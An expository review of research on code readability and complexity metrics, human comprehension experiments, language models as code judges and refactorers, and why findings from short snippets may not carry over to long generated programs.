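A reviewer with a thousand functions to check can't spend 15 minutes on each, so a way to measure which ones are hard to understand would help. Software engineers have two main kinds of measure: complexity metrics, which count things in the code such as lines or branches, and readability scores, which predict how people would rate the code's readability. A computer can calculate both in seconds from the text of the code alone.

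If everything a reader needs is in the text, a good enough formula could determine whether a program is understandable, and an automated search could use that formula as one of its goals. But if readers depend on what they already know, no single score can be right for everyone, because the same function will be easy for one person and hard for another. In Naur's view, a score might predict how quickly a stranger can work out what a program does, but not whether anyone can explain why it is that way.

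### How a learned readability model works

*Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) extends a model that Buse and Weimer first published in 2008, and many later models build on it. They used a tool to cut 100 snippets out of five open-source Java projects. Each snippet contained three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, along with any comments and blank lines around them, and the average length was 7.7 lines. They wanted to remove context and complexity, leaving only what a reader notices line by line.

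For "Learning a Metric for Code Readability", Buse and Weimer had 120 computer science students rate 100 code snippets from 1 to 5, for a total of about 12,000 ratings. They left "readability" mostly undefined and told the students to judge how easy the code was to understand. The students didn't have to answer any questions about what the code did.

The researchers then built the model in four steps:

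1. They described each snippet by 25 numbers, such as the average line length, the most identifiers on any one line and the average number of blank lines. They chose features that don't depend on the length of the code.
2. They averaged the students' ratings for each snippet. The averages formed two clusters, so they called snippets below 3.14 "less readable" and the rest "more readable".
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the 25 numbers. Its estimated probability that a snippet is "more readable" serves as the score.
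4. They repeatedly trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the snippets and tested it on the remaining tenth.

The best classifiers put 75 to 80 percent of snippets in the right group, where guessing would get about half right. The model's score also predicted the students' average rating better than a typical student's ratings did, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.55.

The number of identifiers per line was the strongest single predictor, and the number of characters per line was almost as strong. Code with fewer of either was rated higher. Blank lines also predicted high ratings. Comments had about a third of the predictive power of identifiers per line, and the average length of names had none. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which developers found faults faster when names were words, because the model only counts the characters in a name and so treats accurate and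 misleading names of the same length alike.

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu simplified the model in 2011. They predicted the same ratings more accurately with three features: the number of lines, Halstead volume, and entropy, which measures how varied and unpredictable the symbols are. The first two grow with code length, which Buse and Weimer had tried to keep out of their model.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's earlier model, which added features based on words, such as whether names contain dictionary words, how specific the words are, and whether comments use the same vocabulary as the code. The group tested the model on the older collections of ratings and on 200 new Java snippets rated by nine developers, and found that combining word features with structural ones improved accuracy. Such a model can penalize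 a name like "ayyaoAwyyaky", but it would be much less likely to penalize "replace_phrase" as the name of a function that swaps letters, because the words are ordinary and fit the other names.

### Testing the metrics on what readers understood

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of code that should score well on readability yet be hard to understand. Its four lines fetch the cookies for a web address and attach them to a request. The code is short and the names are clear, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether fetching the cookies might fail or return nothing.

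They tested 121 metrics against readers' performance to find out how common this problem is. Of these, 105 described the code, including the features of the readability models and the score from their own model. Another 11 described the documentation, and five described the developer's experience or the popularity of the libraries in the code. They chose 50 Java methods (functions) of 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known systems, selecting for as much variation as possible on the metrics.

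The 63 participants were 50 students and 13 professional developers. Each received up to eight methods and could look at related code and search the web. For each method, they clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the method disappeared and they answered three questions about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to another part of the system, and the use of an outside component. This produced 444 evaluations, or about nine per method.

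The researchers derived six measures from these answers. One recorded whether the participant got at least two of the three questions right. They correlated the metrics with the other five measures using Kendall's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure of understanding | Metric with the strongest correlation | Correlation |
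|---|---|---|
| The participant claimed to understand | Length of the longest line | −0.13 |
| Time taken to understand | Irregularity of conditions from line to line | 0.11 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | Similarity of vocabulary between blocks of code | −0.16 |
| Correctness and speed combined | Irregularity of conditions from line to line | −0.16 |
| The participant claimed to understand but got most questions wrong | Variation in the placement of fixed values | 0.11 |

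These correlations are very weak, yet they are the strongest among the 73 metrics that remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Fifty-one of the 73 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure. The researchers had also expected similar vocabulary to help, but the correlation was in the opposite direction.

Combining metrics helped somewhat, but the best model for predicting whether a participant would answer at least two questions correctly was still wrong a third of the time. Predictions of how long participants would take had a correlation of at most 0.18 with the actual times. Most of these models also used the participant's experience with Java, in addition to the text.

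Participants' own claims were unreliable too. They said they had understood the method in about 69 percent of evaluations, but they got at least two questions wrong in nearly three in ten of those (about 20 percent of all evaluations). The models were poor at predicting which claims were mistaken.

The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, as one would expect if understanding depends on prior knowledge. This is a serious problem for using a score to certify that a program is understandable, because a score computed only from the code is the same for every reader.

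The test was hard for metrics that describe only the code. Someone who didn't know what "CMS" stands for could get a question wrong even if the method was easy to follow. With about nine evaluations per method, differences between people could also hide a moderate effect of the code. But these questions were still relevant, because readers of real programs need to understand calls to outside code.

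### Metrics and brain activity

*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) tested metrics under conditions that suited them better. Nineteen students read 16 Java snippets in an fMRI scanner and had up to 60 seconds to work out what each would print. The researchers removed clues to the snippets' purpose, so participants had to read bottom-up, using only the code on the screen and their knowledge of Java. One participant's brain data was unusable because of too much movement.

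The study covered 41 metrics but concentrated on four:

- Lines of code.
- A Halstead score, which reflects the number and variety of symbols.
- McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts independent paths through the code. For a single function, it is usually the number of decision points plus one.
- DepDegree, which counts data dependencies. It adds up, for every operation, the earlier assignments that could have supplied the values it uses.

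Five of the 16 snippets show how differently these metrics can turn out:

| Snippet | Lines | Halstead | McCabe | DepDegree | Correct answers | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane check | 17 | 9.0 | 7 | 13 | 100% | 21.5 |
| Sort four elements | 17 | 30.3 | 7 | 61 | 79% | 41.4 |
| Contains substring | 26 | 25.5 | 7 | 29 | 32% | 50.2 |
| Average of array | 17 | 12.6 | 3 | 17 | 47% | 49.0 |
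| Factorial | 12 | 16.5 | 3 | 4 | 95% | 22.3 |

The first three snippets have the same McCabe score of 7, but everyone solved the hurricane check and only 32 percent solved the substring search. In the hurricane check, participants could skip the remaining conditions once they found the one that applied. McCabe's metric counts all the paths, even though a reader needs to follow only one to work out a single result.

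The other metrics do better on this pair, since the substring snippet is longer, uses more symbols and has more data dependencies. But the snippet that sorts four elements has the second-highest Halstead score and by far the highest DepDegree of all 16 snippets, yet 79 percent of participants solved it. Peitek and colleagues point out that in a similar sorting function, each swap of two values takes up one line, so a reader can treat it as a unit and forget the details. DepDegree still counts every dependency in the swap.

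The metrics also underestimate the difficulty of the code that averages an array. Fewer than half the participants solved it, although it has the lowest McCabe score in the study and a low Halstead score. They certainly knew what an average was, but without helpful names they may not have recognized the calculation in time.

Across all 16 snippets, the share of correct answers correlated with the number of lines at −0.46, Halstead at −0.45, and DepDegree at −0.41, but with McCabe at only −0.09. Correlations with response time were weaker, at 0.26 or less.

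The brain data showed a similar pattern. Halstead and DepDegree scores correlated at 0.32 to 0.41 with activity in three regions that researchers link to working memory, the meaning of words and symbols, and combining information. The number of lines correlated that strongly only with activity in the region linked to meaning. McCabe's metric had no correlation above 0.1 with activity in any region.

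Peitek and colleagues also looked at the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when the mind wanders than when a person concentrates. Activity in these regions fell more for snippets with more lines or higher Halstead scores. The researchers suggest that people may see a lot of code and prepare for hard work before they know how difficult it is. If so, part of this correlation reflects how the code looks rather than the effort of understanding it.

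With only 16 snippets, all these correlations are uncertain, and with 41 metrics and several brain regions, some will look strong by chance. The metrics also overlap, since longer snippets tend to have more branches and more data dependencies. Very high McCabe scores might still predict trouble, because no snippet scored above 8, while SonarQube, a popular code-checking tool, warns about functions that score above 10.

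Some metrics predicted performance much better in the experiment by Peitek and colleagues than in the one by Scalabrino and colleagues. One reason is that Peitek and colleagues compared averages for each snippet, which evens out differences between people, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues used individual evaluations. Another likely reason is that participants in the scanner didn't need to know about outside libraries or the purpose of a larger system. Counts of symbols and dependencies seem to help predict how hard it is to trace a short, self-contained piece of code, but they help much less with code whose meaning depends on things elsewhere.

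After the scan, participants sorted the snippets into piles by difficulty. Their judgments correlated with the share of correct answers at −0.77, far more strongly than any of the four metrics did. People who have just tried to solve several problems can apparently tell which were hard, even if they often misjudge whether they have understood a particular method. Buse and Weimer's students, by contrast, rated code without having to do anything with it.

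### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate code, and it may take account of meaning that a formula misses. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) describe CodeQUEST, a system in which GPT-4o rates code on qualities such as readability and security, rewrites it in response to its own criticism, and repeats the process. The system improved 41 of 42 examples, mostly in the early rounds, and its results agreed better with standard code-checking tools than a baseline's did. Neither result shows that people understood the rewritten code better. Language models' ratings can also be inconsistent, as Brown and colleagues found when they asked a model to judge the simplicity of programs.

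Another approach is to measure how surprising the code is to a model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

PPL = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn))^(1/n)

Here p1 is the probability the model gave to the first token, p2 to the second, and so on. If each of four tokens had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options at each token. If one of the four instead had a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises to about 5.3. Researchers can also calculate perplexity for single tokens, to find which ones the model gave a low probability.

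*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity with signs of confusion in people's brains. It used "atoms of confusion", which are small, valid code patterns that often mislead programmers. One example in Java is `R = 3 + V1++`, which adds 3 to the old value of V1 and then increases V1 by one. The clearer version does this in two statements.

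The brain data came from an earlier experiment that combined eye tracking with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. EEG is much faster than fMRI, so researchers can match a response to a single fixation. When people read confusing code, a signal at the front of the head rose about 600 milliseconds after they looked at it. A similar signal appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but sensible way, as in "he bought her a pearl necklace for her birthday", where people expect "collection" instead of "birthday".

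Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's perplexity rose at the confusing patterns, and rose more where the readers' brain response was stronger. The model had no access to the brain data. This suggests that the code it predicted poorly was similar to the code readers found unexpected, probably because both had learned what code usually looks like.

Abdelsalam and colleagues also cite an experiment by Casalnuovo and others that measured performance. Given versions of code that did the same thing, programmers were slower and less accurate with those that had higher perplexity. This is better evidence for a metric than a correlation with ratings, and it supports the theory that readers rely on familiar patterns.

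But readers can't rely on perplexity to detect code that looks familiar and does something else. The experienced developers who mistook replaceChars for an ordinary search-and-replace found too little in the code surprising to notice the difference. Perplexity is also a questionable test of model-written code, because a model tends to generate code to which it assigns a high probability. Earlier research found that perplexity varies less in model-written code than in human code. A low score might therefore show only that the code is typical of model output.

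### Readability faults in model-written code

Readability models were trained on code written by people, so they may not work as well on code from a language model. The 2024 study *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* tested this on 120 AI-generated Java snippets, which 390 programmers rated. Concise code that ran often scored well with both the programmers and the models, but the overall correlation between the programmers' ratings and the models' scores was limited. These scores may therefore be a poor guide even to programmers' opinions of model-written code, let alone their understanding of it.

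Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared the readability of code written by people and by newer language models in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*. They built a scorer from 61 features used in earlier readability research and trained it on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or unreadable. The best version used 25 of the features and classified 77.5 percent of snippets correctly, which is within the range Buse and Weimer reported in 2010 on different snippets.

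The comparison covered 2,735 Python tasks, 1,000 from open-source projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, wrote solutions. The models' code scored higher than the human version 57 percent of the time on the project tasks and 51 percent of the time on the LeetCode problems.

The faults differed even though the scores were similar. Two of the researchers examined 1,000 pairs of programs by hand, using the highest-scoring model's answer for each task, and looked for faults in the lower-scoring program in each pair.

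| Fault | Human-written code | Model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |
| Too few comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |

The human version had the lower score in 733 of the 1,000 pairs, so the researchers had many more chances to find faults in human code. This makes it more striking that they found more complexity and redundant comments in the models' code. They also found three faults that weren't on their original list: unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables that did the same job, and "overblanking" (blank lines that don't separate ideas).

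Buse and Weimer's model could easily score code as more readable for having too many blank lines. In the human code they studied, blank lines went with high ratings, presumably because programmers put them between steps. A program can also have many blank lines that don't separate steps.

Peitek, Hess and Apel examined what happens when someone repeatedly asks a language model to make code more readable. They took 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a teaching collection whose code was already good, and gave each one to GPT-5.1 with the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability." Refactoring code means reorganizing it without changing what it does. They then fed each result back in with the same prompt, for five rounds in all.

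In the first round, only 45 percent of lines stayed the same. The share rose to 76, 86, 89 and 92 percent in later rounds, so the model made most of its changes early but kept making some in every round. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, and from about three methods to about six. Blank lines increased, while comments inside the code almost disappeared. Few changes broke the program, but some did in every round.

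The researchers also started from versions with meaningless names and comments, and from versions with no comments. After five rounds, the results were about as similar to each other whichever version the model started from. Peitek, Hess and Apel think the model has an internalized idea of readable code. This would make its output consistent, and readers might benefit from getting used to one style. But the experiment had no human readers, so it can't show that the style is easier to understand.

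When the prompt emphasized naming, the model kept renaming identifiers on about a fifth of the lines even in later rounds, and sometimes switched back and forth between names. Anyone who had learned the names in one version would have had to learn new ones in the next.

### What happens when a program is optimized for its score

People who build code generators may want to use a readability score as a goal. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, a 2024 paper, discusses reinforcement learning as one way to bring model-written code closer to what developers expect. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. An automated search could do something similar by keeping the programs with the best readability scores.

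This invented function takes a sorted list of positions:

```python
def average_gap(points):
    return max(b - a for a, b in zip(points, points[1:]))
```

The name is false, because the function returns the largest gap between neighbouring positions. For 0, 2 and 10, the gaps are 2 and 8, so it returns 8, while the average is 5. Suppose a generator rewrites it to earn a better readability score:

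```python
def average_gap(points):

    gaps = []

    for a, b in zip(points, points[1:]):

        gap = b - a

        gaps.append(gap)

    return max(gaps)
```

When blank lines are counted, the average line length falls from 40.5 characters to 12.7, and the number of identifiers per line falls from 5 to about 1.5. These features mattered most to Buse and Weimer's students. Some readers will find the loop easier to follow, so part of the improvement may be real. But the blank lines add nothing, and the name is still false. Readers may even trust the name more because the code looks tidy.

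Buse and Weimer warn that their readability model describes which existing code people like and doesn't prescribe how to improve code. They point out that adding five blank lines after every line won't necessarily make code more readable. Their model associates long names with lower ratings, but they say replacing those names with random pairs of letters is unlikely to help.

A score of this kind works because programmers who take care over their code tend to keep lines short and put blank lines in sensible places. These features are therefore signs of care in code that nobody wrote for the score. A generator rewarded for these features can produce them without the care, and the more it optimizes for them, the weaker they become as evidence of care.

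Even without such tricks, choosing programs by a weak score achieves little. If scores and understandability both follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.16, the strongest that Scalabrino and colleagues found, is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.25. A program that scores higher than all but 1 in 740 others would then, on average, be only about as understandable as a program at the 77th percentile of understandability. This optimistically assumes that the correlation stays the same at the extremes.

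Nobody in these studies trained a generator on a readability score and then tested whether people understood its programs, so the size of the problem is unknown. The overblanking that Ye and colleagues found looks like the expected result, but they didn't establish its cause. The models may just be imitating code they have seen.

Simplicity metrics have the same weakness, though it is less severe. Wang and colleagues' search for rock-paper-scissors programs minimized Halstead effort. Such a search tends to produce programs with fewer symbols to keep track of, and Halstead scores did predict how well people performed on short snippets in the scanner. The metric is useful for ruling out needlessly long programs, but a low score doesn't show that anyone will understand the program.

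Buse and Weimer proposed testing which changes actually help by making the ones the model recommends and asking people to rate the new code. Asking those people to predict outputs or find faults too would test understanding as well as appearance. Researchers would need to repeat this as the generator improved, since it could learn to exploit each new version of the score.

A tool could also rewrite code based on how the reader responds to it, instead of on measures of the text. In *GazeCopilot*, Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) had 25 developers read messy code while an eye tracker recorded signs of difficulty, such as long fixations and wide pupils. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, then rewrote the code using a prompt that described these signs. Developers understood the result more accurately than code Copilot had rewritten from their own prompts or from a fixed prompt that assumed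 they were struggling in every way.

Elfares and colleagues conclude that it helps to change only what a particular reader finds difficult. That would fit the finding that understanding varies as much between readers as between methods. But their prompts described the reader's general state, such as long fixations, without identifying the lines that were difficult, so it's unclear how Copilot could have determined which parts to leave alone.

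## Whether findings on code structure from short snippets hold for long programs

Most comprehension experiments used code that fits on a screen or two, and the brain-imaging experiments had to use code that short. A generated program can have thousands of lines. This difference should matter most for findings on structure (how code is laid out, branched, repeated and divided into parts), because long programs have kinds of structure that don't fit in a snippet.

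If access to the text is enough to understand a program, the time needed should grow roughly in proportion to the program's length. If readers rely on familiar patterns, the number of lines should matter less than the number of new ideas. If Naur is right, the hardest thing to understand about a long program is how its parts fit together, which a reader can't learn from any single part.

### Indentation and the code a reader can skip

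Programmers indent lines to show which statements belong together, as in this invented Java fragment:

```java
if (stock > 0) {
    if (price > 50) {
        print(1);
    } else {
        print(2);
    }
} else {
    print(3);
}
```

If "stock" is 0, the reader can jump from the first line to the last "else" and see that the program prints 3. Without indentation, the reader has to match the braces to find which "else" belongs to the first "if".

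For decades, researchers had little evidence that indentation helps. *Indentation in Source Code*, by Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, lists 12 experiments from 1974 to 2019. Seven found no effect, four found a benefit, and one was unclear. In *Indentation*, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce one of the positive results. They had 22 people work out the output of Java snippets with different levels of indentation, and found no effect on comprehension or visual effort. Only one of the positive experiments clearly reported its effect size. In it, students found 25 percent fewer faults in badly indented code, but indentation accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in their results.

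Morzeck and colleagues then ran their own experiment in 2023, timing how long ten students and ten professionals took to give the correct output of Java code made up of if-statements and print statements. Participants took 179 percent longer when the code wasn't indented. Indentation accounted for 83 percent of the variation in times that the other factors in the experiment didn't explain.

A follow-up study with 27 participants tested why indentation speeds up reading. They read computer-generated nests of if-statements, all 29 lines long, and took 113 percent longer without indentation. The slowdown grew from about 75 percent to about 145 percent as indentation let them skip more code. This pattern was clear in the group as a whole but in only 13 of the 27 participants individually.

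The older experiments probably missed the effect because of their tasks. Many used textbook programs such as quicksort, where working out the algorithm may take so much effort that the layout hardly matters. Feitelson similarly argues that indentation can only help with tasks that depend on how the code divides into blocks. The large recent effects come from code in which there is almost nothing to do except find the right block, so the effect in ordinary code is likely to be smaller.

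People who work on long programs often skip code, so indentation may well matter more to them than to someone studying a short algorithm. But an editor can indent a whole program automatically in seconds, so poor indentation need not make a generated program hard to read.

### Conditions and loops

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson's *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* compared different ways of writing a test for whether a number lies in any of several ranges. In the study, 220 professional programmers had to work out which digit each snippet would print.

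The flat version lists the ranges in order: between 0 and 10, between 20 and 30, or between 40 and 50. The tree version splits the ranges into an upper and a lower group, then checks within the group that could contain the number. A computer may need fewer steps with the tree, but a reader has to keep track of which part of the number line each condition refers to.

| Comparison | Average time for correct answers, in seconds | Wrong answers |
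|---|---|---|
| Flat or tree | 17.4 or 21.4 | 11.9% or 25.2% |
| One long condition or several nested ifs | 21.2 or 19.5 | 14.2% or 20.8% |
| Ifs or loops | 17.8 or 40.5 | 21.3% or 38.7% |

The flat version was easier, though the paper reports a standardized effect on time of only about 0.1, where 0.5 counts as medium. The difference in errors was more striking, but it was statistically reliable only when programmers read a single long condition, not nested ifs.

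Ajami and colleagues found no reliable difference between one long condition and the equivalent set of nested ifs, although the nested ifs take up many more lines. Programmers they observed in person said the nested ifs were much easier. A reader can follow nested ifs one step at a time and ignore the branches that don't apply, but has to take in a long condition as a whole.

Loops made by far the largest difference, with a standardized effect of 1.8 on time. A loop that checks three ranges is shorter than three separate checks, but the reader has to work out what happens on each pass. So the number of lines was a poor guide to difficulty even in these small programs.

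### Small patterns that confuse readers

Atoms of confusion, the misleading patterns from the EEG experiment, are the best test of whether findings from snippets carry over to larger programs, because the same team studied them both alone and in whole programs. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (*Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, 2017) collected 19 candidates from winning entries in a contest for unreadable C programs. They then asked 73 people to work out the output of tiny programs that contained a candidate and of equivalent programs that didn't.

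Fifteen of the 19 patterns reliably caused errors. The worst was a number with a leading zero, such as 013, which is base 8 in C and equals 11. Gopstein and colleagues report that it lowered the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for the weakest of the 15.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment in Java with 132 students. Seven of the 14 patterns made errors 2.7 to 56 times more likely. The results therefore depend partly on the language or the readers, but the basic finding still holds.

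In their second experiment, Gopstein and colleagues gave 43 people four of the contest programs, each 14 to 84 lines long after the team tidied the layout and replaced the names. Some people read a program with its confusing patterns, and others read a version without them. Those who read the clearer version were five times as likely to get the entire output right and gave up a quarter as often.

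So the effect didn't disappear in programs of a few dozen lines, and it may have accumulated. If a reader has a 95 percent chance of reading each confusing pattern correctly, and the chances are independent, the probability of reading 20 of them correctly is about 36 percent. But contest entries contain far more of these patterns than normal code does. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted about one every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects. At that rate, a program of 20,000 lines would have about 870, though a reader wouldn't need to trace them all to answer one question. The same study found a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes, which suggests that they cause trouble in real projects too. Another possible explanation is that the patterns are common in code that is difficult for other reasons.

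Correctly predicting a program's output is an imperfect measure of understanding it. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) listened to programmers as they worked through confusing code patterns. Some gave correct answers without understanding the code, and some understood it but made a mistake while working out the answer.

### Repetition

Long functions can be easier to understand than they look if their code is repetitive. *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension* (Jbara and Feitelson, 2014) started from Linux functions with McCabe complexity scores above 100. Common guidelines set the limit somewhere between 10 and 50, yet programmers had maintained some of these functions for years. Many consisted of one repeated pattern.

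Jbara and Feitelson measured this regularity by compression. They stripped each function down to its keywords, braces and indentation, then compressed the result with a standard program that stores repeated text only once. They treated functions that shrank more as more regular. In an earlier survey of 30 Linux functions, programmers rated the more regular ones as less complex, with a correlation of −0.59.

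To find out whether regular code is also easier to understand, they wrote a function that finds the most common digits in a number in three different ways. The repetitive version deals with each digit separately, roughly like this in Python:

```python
if digit == 0:
    zeros = zeros + 1
if digit == 1:
    ones = ones + 1
if digit == 2:
    twos = twos + 1
```

It continues in this way up to 9. Another version keeps all ten counts in a list and updates them with one line, `counts[digit] = counts[digit] + 1`. The third sorts the digits first, so equal digits are next to each other.

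Sixty-four students each received one version. They had to explain what it did, find and fix eight faults, and add a feature.

| Version | Lines | McCabe | Faults fixed | Overall score out of 100 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 125 | 32 | 37.5% | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| Sorting | 48 | 11 | 10.5% | 23.0 | 36.2 |
| List of counts | 29 | 6 | 35.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The repetitive version was more than four times as long as the one with a list, but students did at least as well with it, and the difference in overall scores wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did much better than students given the sorting version. Since the three versions use different methods, some of the gap may be due to the method rather than the repetition.

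In a second experiment, 39 students explained functions that process images. Average scores ranged from 64 to 81 on the repetitive versions and from 48 to 54 on the shorter ones. Students took about the same time on both.

This fits the theory of chunking, since readers who have understood the case for 0 can treat the other nine as copies. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 20 programmers, Jbara and others found that readers skimmed the repeated parts.

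Skimming is risky if one copy differs. For one of their planted faults, Jbara and Feitelson swapped two lines in the case for the digit 2. A reader who has stopped looking closely by then could easily miss the swap.

### How people find their way around large programs

People read a large program differently from a snippet because they can't read it all. Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, videotaped experienced programmers while they extended a personnel database. Those who systematically traced how data moved through the program were more successful than those who read code only as needed.

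The programmers who read systematically may have done better because they learned how the parts of the program affected one another. But the program was small enough to trace in one session. Someone who inherits a million lines can't read all of them systematically, however much better that strategy works.

Observations of professionals confirm that people mix strategies. In the 1990s, Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans watched maintenance programmers work on industrial systems of at least 40,000 lines. In their model, as *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it, programmers work top-down where the code is familiar, switch to bottom-up where it is new, and keep adding what they learn to a store of knowledge about the program. Other researchers saw the same engineer use both the systematic and the as-needed strategy on a huge, partly familiar system, depending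 on the goal.

Xia and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers over a total of 3,148 working hours and attributed about 58 percent of that time to comprehension. This included a good deal of time in web browsers and documents. Developers therefore learn about a program from many sources besides its code, and a program without a human author may have fewer of them.

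Reading a large program requires knowing where to look, and Kuang and colleagues tested whether novices can use experts' knowledge of this. They recorded experts' eye movements in two medium-sized Java code bases, then built an add-on for a popular code editor that showed novices where the experts had looked. Among the 40 novices who took part, those who used the add-on went through the files in an order closer to the experts' order, though this doesn't mean they understood the code as the experts did. There were also signs that they needed less time and mental effort, but the evidence was weaker.

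Kuang and colleagues also describe an experiment on a still larger program, Checkstyle, which has 59,000 lines. The 34 participants answered questions faster and more accurately when they had a tool that showed which parts of the program had run, and in what order. The tool helped them see how distant parts of the program worked together, though it didn't make any line of code clearer.

### How long it takes to read a whole program

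Someone who has to vouch for an entire program may still need to read every line. Software companies have long recommended speed limits for this kind of reading. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested a recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, using records from a training programme in which programmers log their own work. Programmers who kept to the limit found more than half the faults in their code, a larger share than those who read faster, even after adjustment for differences in ability.

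For a rough comparison, students in Jbara and Feitelson's experiment explained the sorting version at about 150 lines an hour, the one with a list at 170, and the repetitive one at 560. These speeds are the length of each version divided by the average time students took to explain it. The table shows how long a program would take at three of these speeds.

| Length of program | 150 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour | 560 lines an hour |
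|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 1.3 hours | 1 hour | 0.4 hours |
| 2,000 lines | 13 hours | 10 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 20,000 lines | 133 hours | 100 hours | 36 hours |

At the recommended speed, 20,000 lines take two and a half working weeks of uninterrupted reading. Someone who can concentrate on code for only four hours a day needs 25 days. If the program contains 100 faults and the reader finds 55 of them, 45 remain after those 25 days.

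Even this is probably optimistic for a generated program. The programmers in the training records were reviewing code they had just written, so they already knew what each part was for. The students' explanations scored only 52 to 70 out of 100 on average, so their speeds don't reflect full understanding.

The calculation also assumes that each line takes as long to read in a large program as in a small one. Repetition would make the average line quicker to read, but readers would lose time going back to earlier files for things they had forgotten and needed to understand a later one. There is no good measurement of the net effect.

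### Why effects measured on snippets may not add up

Participants in an experiment start with the relevant code on the screen, but a developer first has to find it. Suppose a developer spends an hour on a change, 45 minutes finding the right function and 15 minutes reading it. A better structure that cuts reading time by 20 percent would save three minutes, or 5 percent of the whole task. A better file name might save more by making the function easier to find.

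Some problems also become much harder in a long program. Gopstein and colleagues found that useless code had almost no effect on readers, but their example only set a variable to 1 and then immediately to 2, so it was easy to see that the first step did nothing. If the two steps are in different files, the reader has to search the whole program to check that nothing uses the variable in between.

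Connections between distant parts cause the same difficulty in code that does matter. This invented example calculates a price with tax:

```python
rate = 0.2

def with_tax(price):
    return price * (1 + rate)
```

As a snippet, it is trivial, and a price of 100 becomes 120. Now suppose that another file, which handles foreign orders, contains this function:

```python
def start_order(country):
    shop.rate = tax_rates[country]
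```

Here "shop" is the file with the first piece of code. After an order from a country with a tax rate of 5 percent, "with_tax" turns 100 into 105. A reader who has studied every line of "with_tax" will still get this result wrong. Letovsky and Soloway described this danger in plans whose parts lie far apart. Indentation, good names and simple conditions don't remove it, because both functions are already short and clear.

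The number of possible connections between functions grows much faster than the program. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Most pairs don't interact, but a reader can rule them out only if something in the program limits which parts can affect which.

Dividing a program into modules can provide that limit. The rest of the program uses a module through its interface, which is the set of names, inputs and results that other parts depend on. If the tax function took the rate as an input, as in "with_tax(price, rate)", its interface would show everything that affects the answer. A reader could learn what the function does once and then ignore the code inside it.

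Dividing a long program into functions isn't enough to make it easy to understand. The function in the example is already separate, but its interface, "with_tax(price)", doesn't show that it depends on another file. A program cut into a hundred such functions may be harder to understand than one long function, because the reader has to open many files to follow a single calculation. Shneiderman and Mayer's experiment on dividing assembly programs weakly supports this.

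The total effort of understanding a program depends on how much of it a reader can safely skip. Experiments on short snippets can't measure this, because participants can skip at most a few branches.

### Long, repetitive or undivided generated programs

The structural faults with the best evidence behind them are also the easiest to remove. A formatter can indent a generated program, and a tool can rewrite many confusing patterns as longer but clearer statements without changing what the program does. Readers of generated code should expect both. But a program processed this way can still have the tax function's problem throughout.

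Repetition is less of a concern than metrics suggest, provided the copies are identical, because a person can read one copy closely and check the rest with a comparison tool. In human-written code, a copy that differs slightly is usually a mistake or a special case, and someone may remember which. In a search-produced program, the difference may be left over from an edit that had no effect on the score. If there are 50 near-copies, the reader has to investigate each difference, and most of the benefit of repetition is lost.

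Repetition can also make a program harder to change. In Jbara and Feitelson's experiment, students working on the repetitive version did best at adding a feature, but all of the copies were in one function. In a long program, the copies might be spread across many functions, and a developer updating them might miss one.

A reader would have little choice but to trace an undivided program of several thousand lines systematically, which would take weeks. People can avoid this by fixing the interfaces before a search begins. FunSearch's skeleton program for cap sets fixed the interface to the priority function, so readers could study that function separately from the rest of the program, however strange its calculation was. If a search can edit every part of a large program, the result may not divide into parts that readers can study separately.

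Language models divide code into functions without being told to. When Peitek, Hess and Apel repeatedly asked GPT-5.1 to make Java files more readable, the average number of methods doubled. The extra methods help only if a reader can rely on each one's name and inputs without looking inside, which the experiment didn't test.

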